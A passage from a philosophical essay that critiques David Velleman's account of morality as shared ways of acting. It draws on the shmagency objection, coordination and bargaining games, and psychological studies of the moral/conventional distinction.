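The philosopher David Enoch grants that action may have a constitutive aim, but asks why anyone should care about it. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) explains the objection using chess. Advancing your rook may be the correct move, but if the building is about to collapse, you should stop playing and leave. The aim of chess gives you reasons only if you have a reason to be playing.

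Enoch thinks that the aim of action likewise gives you reasons only if you have a reason to be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a creature that he stipulates is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim and is perfectly happy without it. Velleman thinks the aim enables agents to choose between alternatives, commit themselves to future actions and act for reasons, so on his theory a creature without it would be much less like an agent than Enoch supposes. Silverstein compares Enoch's description to describing a game as just like chess, except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules.

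The standard reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, bases this on two features. First, taking part in any other activity is also an exercise of agency, so someone who gives up chess is still an agent. Second, only agents can consider whether they have a reason to be agents. A chess player can stop playing while deciding whether to continue, but nobody can suspend their agency while deciding whether to keep it. A shmagent who demanded a reason would therefore already be an agent. A creature that was truly indifferent might produce the same sounds, but it would not be posing a challenge, just as a parrot reciting them would not.

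People do stop being agents, for example when they fall asleep, so Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word for agency. He points out that he can leave his office only by doing something in his office, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. He prefers to say that only agents can have reasons for acting. An agent can sensibly ask whether to take a nap, and the aim of action helps determine the answer, even if the answer is to stop acting for a while. But someone who is asleep can't have a reason to wake up, because waking up isn't something he could do for a reason.

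*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that the nature of agency can give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) accepts the standard reply's claim that agents would defeat themselves by trying to become shmagents, but argues that the reply ignores shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to enter.

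Silverstein would answer that such a creature can't reason about what to do, so it can't consider the question in the relevant sense. He recognises that some philosophers think even squirrels may act for reasons. But he regards this as a dispute about what action is, and Enoch had promised to accept his opponents' account of action for the sake of argument.

The reply therefore depends on that account. If Hazlett ate his bagel without aiming to make sense, then a creature without that aim can act. Such a creature could perhaps also ask for reasons, and Enoch's question would then be a real one.

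### Leaving a community

Even if the reply succeeds, it defends only an aim that agents have as agents. Velleman also needs people to be bound by the mores of a particular community. An agent, Greta, might plan her days and understand what she does, but have no wish to deal with other people as persons. She could ask why she should care whether the villagers can make sense of her. She has to be an agent to ask this, but she doesn't have to take part in village life. Belonging to a community is like playing chess in that people can step back from it and ask whether they have a reason to go on.

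Velleman's claim that there are no reasons without the drive toward sociality would mean that Greta has none, but she seems to be reasoning well. He has a better argument in *Morality Here and There*. He interprets Aristotle as holding that people can make behaviour their own doing only by trying to do it well. They therefore need to distinguish doing something well from doing it badly, and Velleman argues that they can't do this privately, because they have to make sense of others and to them.

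If you let a child beat you at tennis, you are playing badly but trying to entertain the child well. A spectator who had no idea what counted as entertaining a child well wouldn't know what you were doing.

Standards for doing something well vary from place to place. Velleman describes Clifford Geertz's account of Bali in the 1960s, where doing something well apparently meant doing it in a formal and aesthetically pleasing way. People's motive for conforming was less like guilt than like stage fright, the fear of botching a public performance. Velleman concludes that an agent's local standards share in the authority of his commitment to being the agent of his own behaviour.

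If this is right, mores get their authority from agency itself, and they bind people whether or not those people want company. But Velleman's argument probably shows only that everybody needs some shared standards. Greta may have learned from other people what it is to bake a loaf well, and she may be unable to invent standards from nothing. It doesn't follow that she has to use her neighbours' standards when she bakes alone. She might also be able to learn those of the next valley, just as people who learned their first language from others can emigrate and learn a new one.

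Most people can't easily leave their community, because their families and jobs are there. This gives them good practical reasons to follow local customs, but it isn't the kind of inescapability that answers Enoch's objection. Ferrero distinguishes the inescapability of agency from coercion. Someone forced at gunpoint to finish a game of chess may make all the right moves without caring about winning.

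Enoch has also suggested that someone who can't escape agency might still take part in it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero answers that pretending to be an agent is a way of being one. This answer doesn't work for communities, because people can pretend to be ordinary members without accepting the community's reasons. An anthropologist living among people who admire the rich could learn to show admiration at the right moments and to understand her hosts when they did the same. They would find her easy to interpret, though they would be wrong about what she admired. She would have a reason to share their admiration only if she wanted them to be right about her.

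## Why shared ways of acting might be moral ones

The first four steps of the argument allow a group to converge on cruelty. Its members could still understand one another perfectly well, and if a community's mores give its members reasons, they would have reasons to be cruel. In the fifth step, Velleman argues that groups tend not to converge on cruel mores.

Velleman was more hopeful in 2009, in a passage from *How We Get Along* that Walden quotes. It describes how people would deal with one another after a very long period of practical reasoning. They would share values and scenarios, make fewer private exceptions for themselves, have less occasion to deceive, draw no "unnecessary distinctions among persons", and have something recognisable as a conscience. Walden adds that Velleman has since backed away from this picture because he came to think that agency varies too much between societies.

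In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman claims only a family resemblance between ways of life and morality as we know it. He sometimes says that ways of life tend to be recognisably moral, and sometimes that every community must have a recognisably moral way of life. Since his arguments concern what people are likely to converge on, they could establish only the tendency, which allows exceptions.

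### What human nature rules out

Velleman first argues that human beings can't help converging on some attitudes. People dislike pain, separation and frustration, and they like pleasure, company and using a skill fluently. They take an interest in human faces and bodies, start out disliking snakes, spiders, blood and the dark, and have a fight-or-flight response as well as the usual bodily appetites. A community could not make itself easier to understand by expecting its members to enjoy toothache, because nobody could comply.

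Attitudes also have to fit together, as they did in the case of admiration. Parents who feel the usual distress at separation from their children would find it hard to make sense of a custom of leaving babies with passing strangers. They would need some further belief to explain it, such as that the strangers were gods.

These limits still leave plenty of room for cruelty. People who dislike pain mostly dislike their own. Everyone in a crowd enjoying a public execution may hate pain and feel faint at the sight of their own blood, and each understands why the others have come. The fight-or-flight response is as much a part of human nature as the liking for company, so people are capable of feuds as well as hospitality.

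Kauppinen's review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism* mentions a further consideration from another chapter, that many kinds of interaction are impossible unless people recognise and value each other as self-aware. The part about recognition is convincing, since a master who gives orders to a slave has to treat her as someone who knows what an order is and that he is giving her one. But he can do this while valuing her only for her work.

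Velleman doesn't expect human nature to produce morality on its own. In his second argument, he tries to explain why communities draw on people's sociable tendencies more than their hostile ones.

### Rowers and sofa movers

David Hume described two people rowing a boat without having promised each other anything. If each has one oar, neither can leave the work to the other, because the boat will go round in circles. David Lewis assumed that the rowers must keep their strokes in time, but Velleman points out that they need only do equal amounts of work. They can settle on a level of effort without speaking if one level is obviously best for both of them, high enough to get them across and low enough not to wear them out.

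Two people carrying a sofa are in the same position. They have to lift their ends at the same speed and to the same height, so they will settle on an amount of force that lifts the sofa without hurting anyone's back. If they were hoisting it with a block and tackle, either could slack off and let the other pull.

A simple game shows why the rowers don't shirk. Each chooses an effort from 0 to 3, where 3 is the hardest they can row in comfort. The boat's progress depends on the lower effort, so each rower's payoff is twice the lower effort minus their own effort. If both row at 3, each gets 6 − 3 = 3. If one eases off to 2, that rower gets 4 − 2 = 2 and the other gets 4 − 3 = 1. Shirking makes the shirker worse off, so the rowers don't need sympathy, promises or police to keep rowing hard.

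Unlike the rowers, who want to reach the far bank, the people Velleman describes want to be understood. To understand one another, they too have to act alike, and their ordinary likes and dislikes make some shared ways of acting better for everyone than others. Suppose a community could converge on either feeding guests or insulting them, and both customs would be equally easy to interpret. Everybody is sometimes a guest and would rather be fed than insulted, so feeding guests is the obvious choice.

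The rowing game has other stable outcomes. If both row at 1, each gets 2 − 1 = 1, and a rower who alone raised their effort to 3 would get 2 − 3 = −1. Like the community with the worse greeting, the rowers could be stuck with a custom that neither prefers. Velleman's argument depends on the best level being so obvious that everybody starts there.

### Whether obvious is enough

In 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published experiments on a game with almost the same payoffs as the rowing game, but for any number of players. Crawford (1991) describes the experiments in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. In each round, everyone in a group chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each then received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for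 every unit of their own effort.

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when anyone else had chosen 1 earned $0.10. Even without training in game theory, people can see that the group should choose 7.

In groups of 14 to 16 people, first choices varied widely and then fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% of the participants were choosing the lowest effort. Pairs who stayed together did very well, with 90% choosing the highest effort within seven rounds. When people changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

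The large groups had understood the game. When the researchers made effort free, 84% of participants immediately chose 7, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% had dropped to 1 within five rounds.

Choosing 7 is riskier in a larger group. Suppose you think that each of the others will independently choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 earns you $1.30 if they all choose 7 and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 earns $0.70 for certain. So choosing 7 earns more on average only if the chance that they all choose 7 is more than one half. In a pair, you need to think your partner is more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 15, you need to be more than 95% sure that each of the other 14 will. If each of them were 90% likely to choose 7, there would be only a 23% chance that all of them did.

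In similar experiments, the average choice in the final round was about 3.5 to 4 in groups of three and about 1.5 in groups of six. Velleman's rowers and sofa movers succeed partly because they work in groups of only two.

He could answer that most customs don't require a whole village to act at once. Greeting someone or feeding a guest involves only two people. Crawford's analysis of a simplified version of the game partly supports this answer. When people meet in random pairs, hard work is the better choice as long as more than half the population works hard, so a community that starts with a hard-working majority will keep it. But a single lazy person makes hard work a mistake when everybody plays together. The pairs who changed partners are probably the experimental group most like neighbours dealing with one another, and they neither improved steadily nor collapsed.

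Real communities also have advantages that groups of strangers in a laboratory lack. The economist Roberto Weber found that large groups could keep their effort high if they grew slowly out of small ones and newcomers knew the group's history. Most people join their community in much this way, as children. The economist Chris Starmer and his colleagues found in experiments that close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better outcomes, mainly, it seemed, because members expected more of each other, and less because they cared more about each other's earnings. This helps Velleman's case, since people who understand one another well should know what to expect.

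Some remedies fit Velleman's argument less well. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, report that groups coordinate better when they bargain over the proceeds than when everyone automatically receives an equal share. Bargaining can discipline people who contribute little. But Velleman wants to show that good customs arise from "spontaneous, unmanaged coordination", and a group that negotiates over who deserves what is managing its own coordination.

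### Two people on a tandem

Velleman contrasts the rowing boat with a tandem bicycle, on which each rider is tempted to ease off and let the other do most of the work. He suggests this may be why people use tandems for sightseeing and rarely for transport.

Suppose each rider gets 0.6 times the total effort, minus their own effort. If both pedal at 3, each gets 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. If the rear rider rests while the front rider pedals at 3, the rear rider gets 1.8 and the front rider gets 1.8 − 3 = −1.2. A rider gets back only 0.6 for each unit of effort they put in, so each does better by resting, whatever the other does. If both rest, the bicycle doesn't move and both get nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

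Many moral rules deal with things people do together. Someone who has already received their side of a bargain may gain by not delivering what they promised, and a household that draws water from the village well may gain by staying at home on the day everyone cleans it. Everyone benefits when people honour bargains and clean wells, but the need to coordinate doesn't sustain these practices.

The need to be understood discourages departures from ordinary behavior that others would notice and find baffling, but shirking is usually neither noticed nor baffling. If riders ordinarily pedal, one who rests is departing from ordinary behavior. Resting gains the rider 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so the rider would pedal if being hard to understand were worse than losing 1.2. But a lazy rider isn't hard to understand, because laziness is familiar. A rider at the back can also rest without being seen, since the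 person in front is looking at the road.

Velleman gives another argument in a note about why communities penalise nonconformists. He denies that they do so because nonconformity is harmful in itself. He argues that if everybody knows exceptions will be penalised, people will converge on the rule they would like to have, which is one of pro-social behaviour.

A tandem club might fine members 2 for departing from what its riders ordinarily do. If they ordinarily pedal at 3, a member who rests gets 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, which is worse than the 0.6 they would get by pedalling. The fine makes the tandem like a rowing boat, where each person does best by doing what the other does. But if riders ordinarily rest, a member who pedals at 3 gets 1.8 − 3 − 2 = −3.2 instead of 0. The same fine then keeps a useless rule in place, and it could do the same for a vicious one.

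Velleman would say that people will choose the better rule, knowing that the fine will uphold it. They probably would if they founded the club at a meeting. But in a community that already has customs, the penalties fall on whoever departs from them first. Someone also has to watch the riders and collect the fines, which takes effort, and each member would prefer to leave it to the others, so enforcing the rule raises the same problem as riding the tandem.

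In *The disunity of the moral*, Adam Morton (1996) describes a working moral code as a "rough equilibrium". If many people stopped complying, everybody would suffer, but one person or a handful may gain by cheating. He therefore expects petty violations that don't threaten the code to be common, and expects people to deceive themselves about how often they commit them. This seems a fair description of most communities, and it explains why people set up rewards and punishments even where everybody benefits from the code.

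### Dividing ten

In the rowing game, both rowers have the same favourite outcome. Suppose instead that hill people and valley people meet at a market and have to divide a profit of 10 from each joint sale. The two traders in each sale name their shares at the same time. Each gets what they asked for if the shares add up to 10 or less, and otherwise neither gets anything.

By custom, the hill trader asks for 7 and the valley trader for 3. Neither can gain by departing from the custom while the other follows it. A valley trader who asked for 5 would get nothing, because the two requests would add up to 12, which is more than there is to divide. A hill trader who asked for 5 would get 5 instead of 7. The custom is also very easy to understand, because two traders know what each will ask for as soon as they see each other's clothes.

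| Game | Custom | If both follow it | If one person departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing | Both row at 3 | 3 each | 2 for easing off to 2 |
| Tandem | Both pedal at 3 | 0.6 each | 1.8 for resting |
| Dividing 10 | Hill asks for 7, valley for 3 | 7 and 3 | 0 for a valley trader who asks for 5 |

Velleman says that coordination favours "mutual benefit over mutual harm". The market custom is mutually beneficial, since both traders end up better off than if the deal had collapsed. He could therefore count it among the misguided versions of morality that his argument allows for. But then the argument has little to do with fairness, which most people would consider a central theme of any morality.

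An equal split would be stable too, and it seems the obvious place to converge for two strangers with nothing to tell them apart. It is less clearly so for people who can see that they belong to different groups, because what the two groups did last time is also obvious. Velleman says only that the sofa movers will converge on the best level of force "if there is one", and no arrangement is best for both sides when each prefers a different one.

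His argument about coordination therefore works for one kind of situation, in which each person does best by matching the others and everyone ranks the possible matches in the same order. Even then, it works best in small groups or among people who trust each other. Customs about greetings, taking turns to speak and how to carry heavy things are mostly of this kind. Customs about honesty under temptation are like the tandem example, and those about wages, housework and inheritance are often like the market example.

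Morton takes a similar view of whole moral codes. He says that, even given what people actually want, many sets of norms would usually leave them generally well off, and typically some people would do better under one set and some under another. A society's members settle on one mainly because their shared assumptions about how people behave make it the only one they expect each other to follow. Morton is the philosopher most sympathetic to the idea that people understand each other through their norms, but he doubts that this makes the norms the best available for everyone.

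### How an unfair custom can begin

An unfair custom can arise without anyone intending it. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated people who repeatedly met in pairs to divide a pie. Each could ask for 30%, 50% or 70%, and if the two demands added up to more than the whole pie, both people got nothing. Everyone remembered what their last few partners had asked for and usually chose the demand that would do best against partners like those, but occasionally chose at random.

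In the first simulations, all the people were alike. In one run with 100 people who each remembered ten encounters, most were asking for half after 80 periods. In another run, people had learned to ask for either 70% or 30%. Their demands often failed to match, and they received about a quarter of a pie on average. This lasted for more than a billion periods. Someone who has never met a partner asking for half has no reason to ask for half, because asking for 70% does just as badly against partners who ask for 70% and better against those who ask for 30%.

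Axtell and his colleagues then considered people with a visible but meaningless mark, such as brown or blue eyes. A run of coincidences could lead people to expect blue-eyed partners to ask for more. Brown-eyed people would then do best by asking for less, which would confirm the expectation. The resulting norm gave one group more than the other only because of how past interactions had gone. Axtell and his colleagues mention real discriminatory norms, including leaving property to the eldest son and the custom, once common in the southern United States, of Black people sitting at the back of the bus.

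Their mathematical results are somewhat encouraging for Velleman. If people seldom choose at random, then after a long enough time the population is more likely to be sharing equally than unequally, which resembles his 2009 claim about the very long run. But the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the population and the length of people's memories. With just ten people who remembered 13 encounters and chose at random 10% of the time, moving from the quarrelsome state to equal shares took more than 100,000 periods on average.

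The models in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) add work to the bargaining. Two people first decide how hard to work on a joint project, then divide a product worth 10, each asking for 4, 5 or 6. Time not spent on the project is also worth something. If they do equal work and take equal shares, each ends up with 10, counting free time. But it is also stable for one person to do little work and take 6, ending up with 12, while the other works hard and takes 4, ending up with 8. If the hard worker asks for 5 instead, the division fails and the hard worker ends up with 4.

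In most of the models Cochran and O'Connor examined, two groups with identical skills and preferences were more likely to develop an inequitable convention than an equitable one. Letting people adjust their demands to how hard their partner had worked did little to make equitable conventions more likely.

Group size can matter as well. In models of this type, a minority tends to end up with the smaller share simply because its members often meet members of the majority, who seldom meet them. The minority therefore learns faster how to deal with the other group. If cautious demands are the safer choice early on, the minority learns to make them before the majority has learned much, and the majority can then learn to ask for more. The philosopher Justin Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect. It is stronger if people dislike risk or if the groups already have discriminatory norms.

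The people in these models can't complain, explain themselves or organise. If all the valley traders agreed to start asking for 5, the hill traders would soon have to accept it. The models show that unfair customs can arise without prejudice, but not that people have to live with them. Still, an organised refusal is not unmanaged coordination, so it doesn't support Velleman's claim about what unmanaged coordination tends to produce.

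The models also cast doubt on his earlier suggestion that the need to be understood discourages unnecessary distinctions among people. Crawford describes two drivers who reach a crossroads at the same time. One needs to go and the other to stop, but they have no way to tell which of them should go. If half of all drivers go and half stop, two drivers get it right only half the time, but with a traffic light they can get it right every time.

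When people have to play different parts, visible differences between them can show who does what, as a traffic light does for drivers. If everybody expects the man to speak first and the woman to pour the tea, each knows what to do and what the other is doing. But a light turns green for each driver about equally often, whereas a person's sex or skin colour gives them the same part every day. A community could use fairer signals, such as who arrived first or who spoke first last time. These would be just as intelligible, so the need to be understood gives people no reason to switch to them.

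### Moral themes in many societies

Velleman compares the differences between communities' mores to variations on a theme. Anthropological surveys give this some support. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. The judgments were uniformly positive, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry later used a computer to count relevant words in ethnographic texts on 256 societies, and again found most of the seven in most places.

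The method has some weaknesses. Ethnographers are often outsiders and may describe what they see in their own moral vocabulary. Counting words can show that a text discusses bravery, but it is weaker evidence of how much the people it describes care about bravery. And because the researchers were looking for cooperative behaviour, their results can't show how much of each society's morality has nothing to do with cooperation.

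Some of the seven themes are also compatible with great injustice. A valley trader who asks for only 3 because the hill people are her superiors is following one theme, deference to superiors. Tenants who respect their landlord's prior possession of the land are following another. Surveys like these support the claim that moralities resemble one another, but the similar moralities include unfair ones.

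It is also not clear that intelligibility explains the resemblance. Curry and his colleagues derived their list from a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and the theory gives no special role to people's need to understand one another. Morton starts from the fact that people live in groups, where they can gain by cooperating, by pretending to cooperate, and by spotting those who pretend. They cannot work out the best compromise in every case, so they rely on shared codes. He requires that everyone be able to understand the code, but that is a much weaker condition than needing to understand each other.

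A third explanation, from the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello (2019), is that the sense of obligation comes from depending on a partner in a joint activity. Two people who depend on each other in this way form a "we", and each then feels pressure to live up to what "we" expect. Children show this sense of obligation toward partners in a shared activity before showing it more widely.

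The custom of returning favours may help to decide between these explanations. Once you have received a favour, you can gain by not returning it, even if everyone else returns theirs. Theories of cooperation predict that communities will have moral rules for such cases, because that is where people need rules most. Velleman's argument about unmanaged coordination doesn't predict a rule of returning favours unless he adds penalties for breaking it. If the custom is as widespread as the surveys suggest, moralities have more in common than his argument can explain.

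He could combine the two approaches. The need to be understood might explain why the members of a community share one set of rules and follow them in recognisable ways, while the benefits of cooperation explain what the rules are about. This is plausible, and it fits his view that human nature limits what people can converge on. But the shared ways of acting would then get most of their moral content from the benefits of cooperation rather than from intelligibility.

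### People outside the boat

The two rowers may be on their way to rob a village. Their need to pull equally hard gives them a reason to treat each other fairly, but not to turn back. Raiders, slave traders and occupying armies have likewise often had strict codes of loyalty and fair sharing among themselves.

Tomasello holds that when a child's sense of obligation spreads beyond immediate partners, it extends to members of the child's own group and not to outsiders. Walden makes a related objection to Velleman. If moral customs matter because they help me make sense of myself among others, then other people merit moral treatment only insofar as they take part in the scenarios that help me. This conflicts with the common view that someone can be entitled to decent treatment without being useful to us.

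Velleman expects people to have to deal with a wider range of others. If travel and communication mean that everyone has to be ready to deal with almost anyone, he writes, a single global way of life may develop. This would give people a motive to become intelligible to distant strangers, and perhaps to find arrangements that suit both sides. But the hill and valley traders had always dealt with each other at the market and understood each other very well.

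## Whether the result is morality or only custom

Besides their way of dividing profits, the hill and valley traders probably have rules about how to greet a buyer and which hat to wear on market days. If Velleman is right, all these rules get their authority from the traders' need to understand one another. It is then unclear what would make some of them moral rules and others only manners.

### One source for manners and morals

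Sarkissian thinks Velleman can't systematically distinguish morality from custom. If the ban on cruelty and a rule about forks have the same source, they may differ only in degree. Morals and mores then seem to have the same status, whether that lowers morals or raises mores.

Velleman accepts much of this. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he declines to define morality and says it should not surprise us if relativism rules out a universal definition. Instead, he points to a family of similar mores and tells the reader, "you know which one it is". But readers know this because they grew up with one set of mores in that family. Someone who grew up elsewhere might start from a different example and group different mores with it.

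Other philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, they spent decades, starting in the early 1950s, trying to say what makes a judgment moral rather than, say, legal or aesthetic. Some proposed that moral rules apply to everyone alike, others that they override all other rules or serve the good of everyone. William Frankena pointed out that "moral" can mean the opposite of "immoral" or of "non-moral". An appalling code can still be moral in the second sense, which is the one Velleman needs.

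A difference of degree might be enough to separate morality from custom. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats calling a norm moral as a claim that it is very important and should take precedence over others. On this view, moral norms aren't a separate kind of norm, just as urgent tasks aren't a separate kind of task.

Velleman would still have to explain why rules against cruelty matter more than table manners. He can't just say that people who break the more important rules are harder to understand. Stealing a coat in January is worse than wearing a swimsuit to a funeral, but it is easier to understand.

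A better way to distinguish moral rules from customs would be to look at how much else in a community's outlook depends on them. People who stopped minding cruelty would have to change how they felt about pain, children, friendship and punishment, whereas people who stopped using forks would have to change very little else. This test correctly classes the ban on cruelty as moral and the use of forks as custom. However, in a community organised around caste, as much might depend on a rule about who may eat with whom as on the ban on cruelty.

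Sarkissian also works out which norms Velleman should expect in every well-functioning morality. These norms require people to conserve their shared ways of acting, make themselves interpretable, and interpret others charitably. None concerns harm or fairness, and a gang could follow all three.

### Rites, manners and soup

Sarkissian finds a similar mixture of morals and manners in early Confucianism. The *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, gives a central place to *li*, a term that covers funerals, weddings and sacrifices to ancestors as well as everyday demeanour and manners. Sarkissian compares *li* to Velleman's doables because *li* gives people shared ways of expressing attitudes that others will recognise.

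Small details of li can matter greatly. Confucius accepts a change from hemp to silk in ceremonial hats, which had economic causes and did not interfere with the ritual. In the same passage, he rejects the newer habit of bowing after climbing the temple steps instead of before. The bow at the bottom is a request for permission to go up, so someone who waits until the top to bow has presumed that permission. Confucius considered this arrogant, though a visitor might see little difference between the two bows.

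In 1976, the philosopher Henry Rosemont argued that the Confucian term li always means morals, manners, custom and religious propriety together. He expected other philosophers to be aghast that Confucius did not clearly separate telling lies from slurping soup. But he pointed out that if someone slurped so loudly that everyone else at the table lost their appetite, it would be hard to say where boorish behaviour ended and immoral behaviour began.

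Rosemont is right that bad manners can be morally serious. But he argues that slurping is serious because it upsets people, so he seems to rely on a difference between upsetting people and merely breaking a custom. In a town where slurping was a compliment to the cook, it would upset no one, while kicking someone under the table would still hurt.

In Confucian texts, the closest thing to a separate moral standard is *yi*, a sense of what is right in situations that no ritual covers. But Sarkissian thinks that *yi* requires a feeling for the spirit of the rituals, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

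### Turiel's test

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test of whether people distinguish offences like kicking from offences like slurping. The leading developmental psychologists, Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, thought that young children see all rules as commands that adults enforce. Turiel and his colleagues told children about various kinds of misbehaviour and asked whether each was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in other places or at other times. The answers tended to fall into two patterns.

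| | Moral pattern | Conventional pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical example** | Hitting another child | Wearing pyjamas to school |
| **If someone in authority allows it** | Still wrong | No longer wrong |
| **In other places and times** | Still wrong | Not necessarily wrong |
| **Why it is wrong** | It harms someone, is unjust or violates rights | It breaks a custom, disrupts order or leads to punishment |

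Most children responded differently to the two kinds of example by the age of four. This was good evidence against Piaget and Kohlberg, but it doesn't show that the children were right, because people can believe a rule holds everywhere when it doesn't.

Richard Shweder and his colleagues doubted that people in other cultures would distinguish morality from custom in the same way. They interviewed Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Americans living near the University of Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. The Hindus also considered it a serious moral offence for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

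Turiel's group replied that the Hindus believed the son's meal would prevent his father's soul from receiving salvation. The Hindus might therefore agree with the Americans that harming people is wrong and disagree only about what harms them. In two more recent studies, Berniūnas and colleagues asked participants directly whether actions such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag harmed anyone. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers even about many actions they considered harmless.

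Another series of experiments used an example much like Rosemont's. Shaun Nichols described Bill, a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water before drinking it. People tended to think this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, and Nichols suggested that disgust made them treat it like a moral offence. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants said Bill's behaviour negatively affected the other guests. These participants were more likely to say that he shouldn't do it even with permission.

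Royzman and his colleagues later distinguished harms that depend on existing norms from harms that don't. If everybody agreed that pyjamas were fine at school, wearing them would not upset anyone, but torturing a puppy would hurt the puppy whatever people agreed on. Any harm in Rosemont's soup example depends on existing norms, as it does with the pyjamas. The distinction does not require a definition of morality, and most people would expect any account of morality to explain why the distinction matters.

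### Whipping, spanking and slavery

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, objected that researchers had tested almost only schoolyard offences. Even a study of psychopathic murderers in prison had used them. Kelly's team gave 1,635 adults online a wider range of examples. Each person read two versions of one scenario and said whether the action was OK. In six of the scenarios, the versions differed in whether the action was prohibited.

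| Action | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Other scenarios varied the time or place. Many participants thought whipping a drunken sailor was OK 300 years ago but not in 2004. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11% of participants thought was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% thought was OK in the American South.

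One could reply that people who accept spanking when it is allowed don't consider it a wrongful harm. They may object only to a teacher who disobeys the law and her principal. This is plausible, but it makes Turiel's claim harder to test. If a harm counts as wrongful only when people condemn it regardless of authority, his claim that people condemn wrongful harms regardless of authority is true by definition.

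The results suggest that people let local rules determine whether some kinds of harm, such as harm done for discipline or training, are acceptable. But nearly nine in ten people condemned slavery in both settings, so they don't treat all harm this way.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking the moral–conventional divide* (Kimbrough and Thrasher, 2025) reports two studies with 731 participants that varied whether an action fitted or violated the local consensus. Participants judged six stories, five of them on topics usually considered moral, and their judgments consistently shifted toward what the local people accepted. They found even harmful acts more acceptable when the local people approved of them, although harm limited how far their judgments shifted. The consensus mattered more when the story was set in the distant past or in an unfamiliar society.

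Approval by an authority made almost no difference, but in the study by Kelly and colleagues, official rules seemed to matter a great deal. One possible explanation is that people take a law or a military order as a sign of what the community accepts. Velleman could welcome this explanation, because he thinks moral reasons depend on what a community has converged on and not on what anyone commands.

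*No Fair!* (2026) also casts doubt on how clearly young children draw the distinction. It reports that most four-year-olds thought misbehaviour would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it, whether it was a moral offence (70%), a departure from equal shares (68%) or a breach of convention (64%). The differences were not statistically reliable. Four-year-olds may still see a difference, but this finding is not what Turiel's early results suggested.

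*Unfairness isn't morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* (DeJong, 2026) describes two studies at Michigan State University, which found that four-year-olds may not see unfairness as a clear moral violation unless someone draws their attention to the harm it does. In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, participants likewise saw norms about harm as the most internalized, in that people seemed to follow them for their own sake and with little concern for their reputations. But the other norms did not divide clearly into moral and social ones.

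According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether Turiel's test identifies moral judgments. The recent findings fit a scale, with harm near one end, better than a sharp boundary. This suits a theory in which morals and manners differ only in degree, though people's judgments could form a scale even if morals and manners had different sources.

### Why harm seems different

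Velleman denies that anything is wrong independently of every community's point of view. He therefore has to explain why people think torturing a puppy would be wrong even if everybody approved.

He could say that people judge other communities from their own standpoint, so a child asked about a school that allows hitting will apply the reasons she has learned at home. But she would judge a school that allows pyjamas from the same standpoint, and according to Turiel she gives a different answer about that school.

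A better explanation uses Velleman's claim that human nature limits what people can converge on. A teacher's announcement can stop pyjamas from bothering anybody, but it can't stop a punch from hurting, and children may notice this. It would also make sense for people to be less firm about whipping and spanking, because communities have varied in how much pain they excuse for the sake of discipline, even though everyone dislikes being hurt.

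People may also think a rule is independent of opinion because they have never met anyone who rejects it. In research described by PsyPost, adults and children aged four to six considered disagreements about right and wrong. They were more likely to say that only one person could be right about a widely shared belief, such as one about hitting, than about a controversial one, such as one about small lies.

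Sarkissian explains the Confucians' confidence in a similar way. They were not relativists. They knew of no culture that seemed to them comparable to that of the Zhou dynasty, so they naturally supposed that there was only one correct way of life.

But perhaps almost everyone condemns hitting because it is plainly wrong, and people recognise this when they say that only one side can be right. The association between agreement and apparent objectivity doesn't show which explains the other.

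Velleman can therefore explain how people might form the belief if it were false, but that is not evidence that it is false. He can also agree that the puppy's pain is the reason not to torture it, with the community's shared attitudes as only the frame of reference. But he must add that the pain would not be a reason outside any such frame. Most people will find this much harder to accept about pain than about wealth.

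### A landlord's one kindness

Clea Rees's second argument is that some people with familiar vices would make no more sense to themselves or others if they reformed, and some would even make more sense if they became worse. If so, the aim of being intelligible can favour vice.

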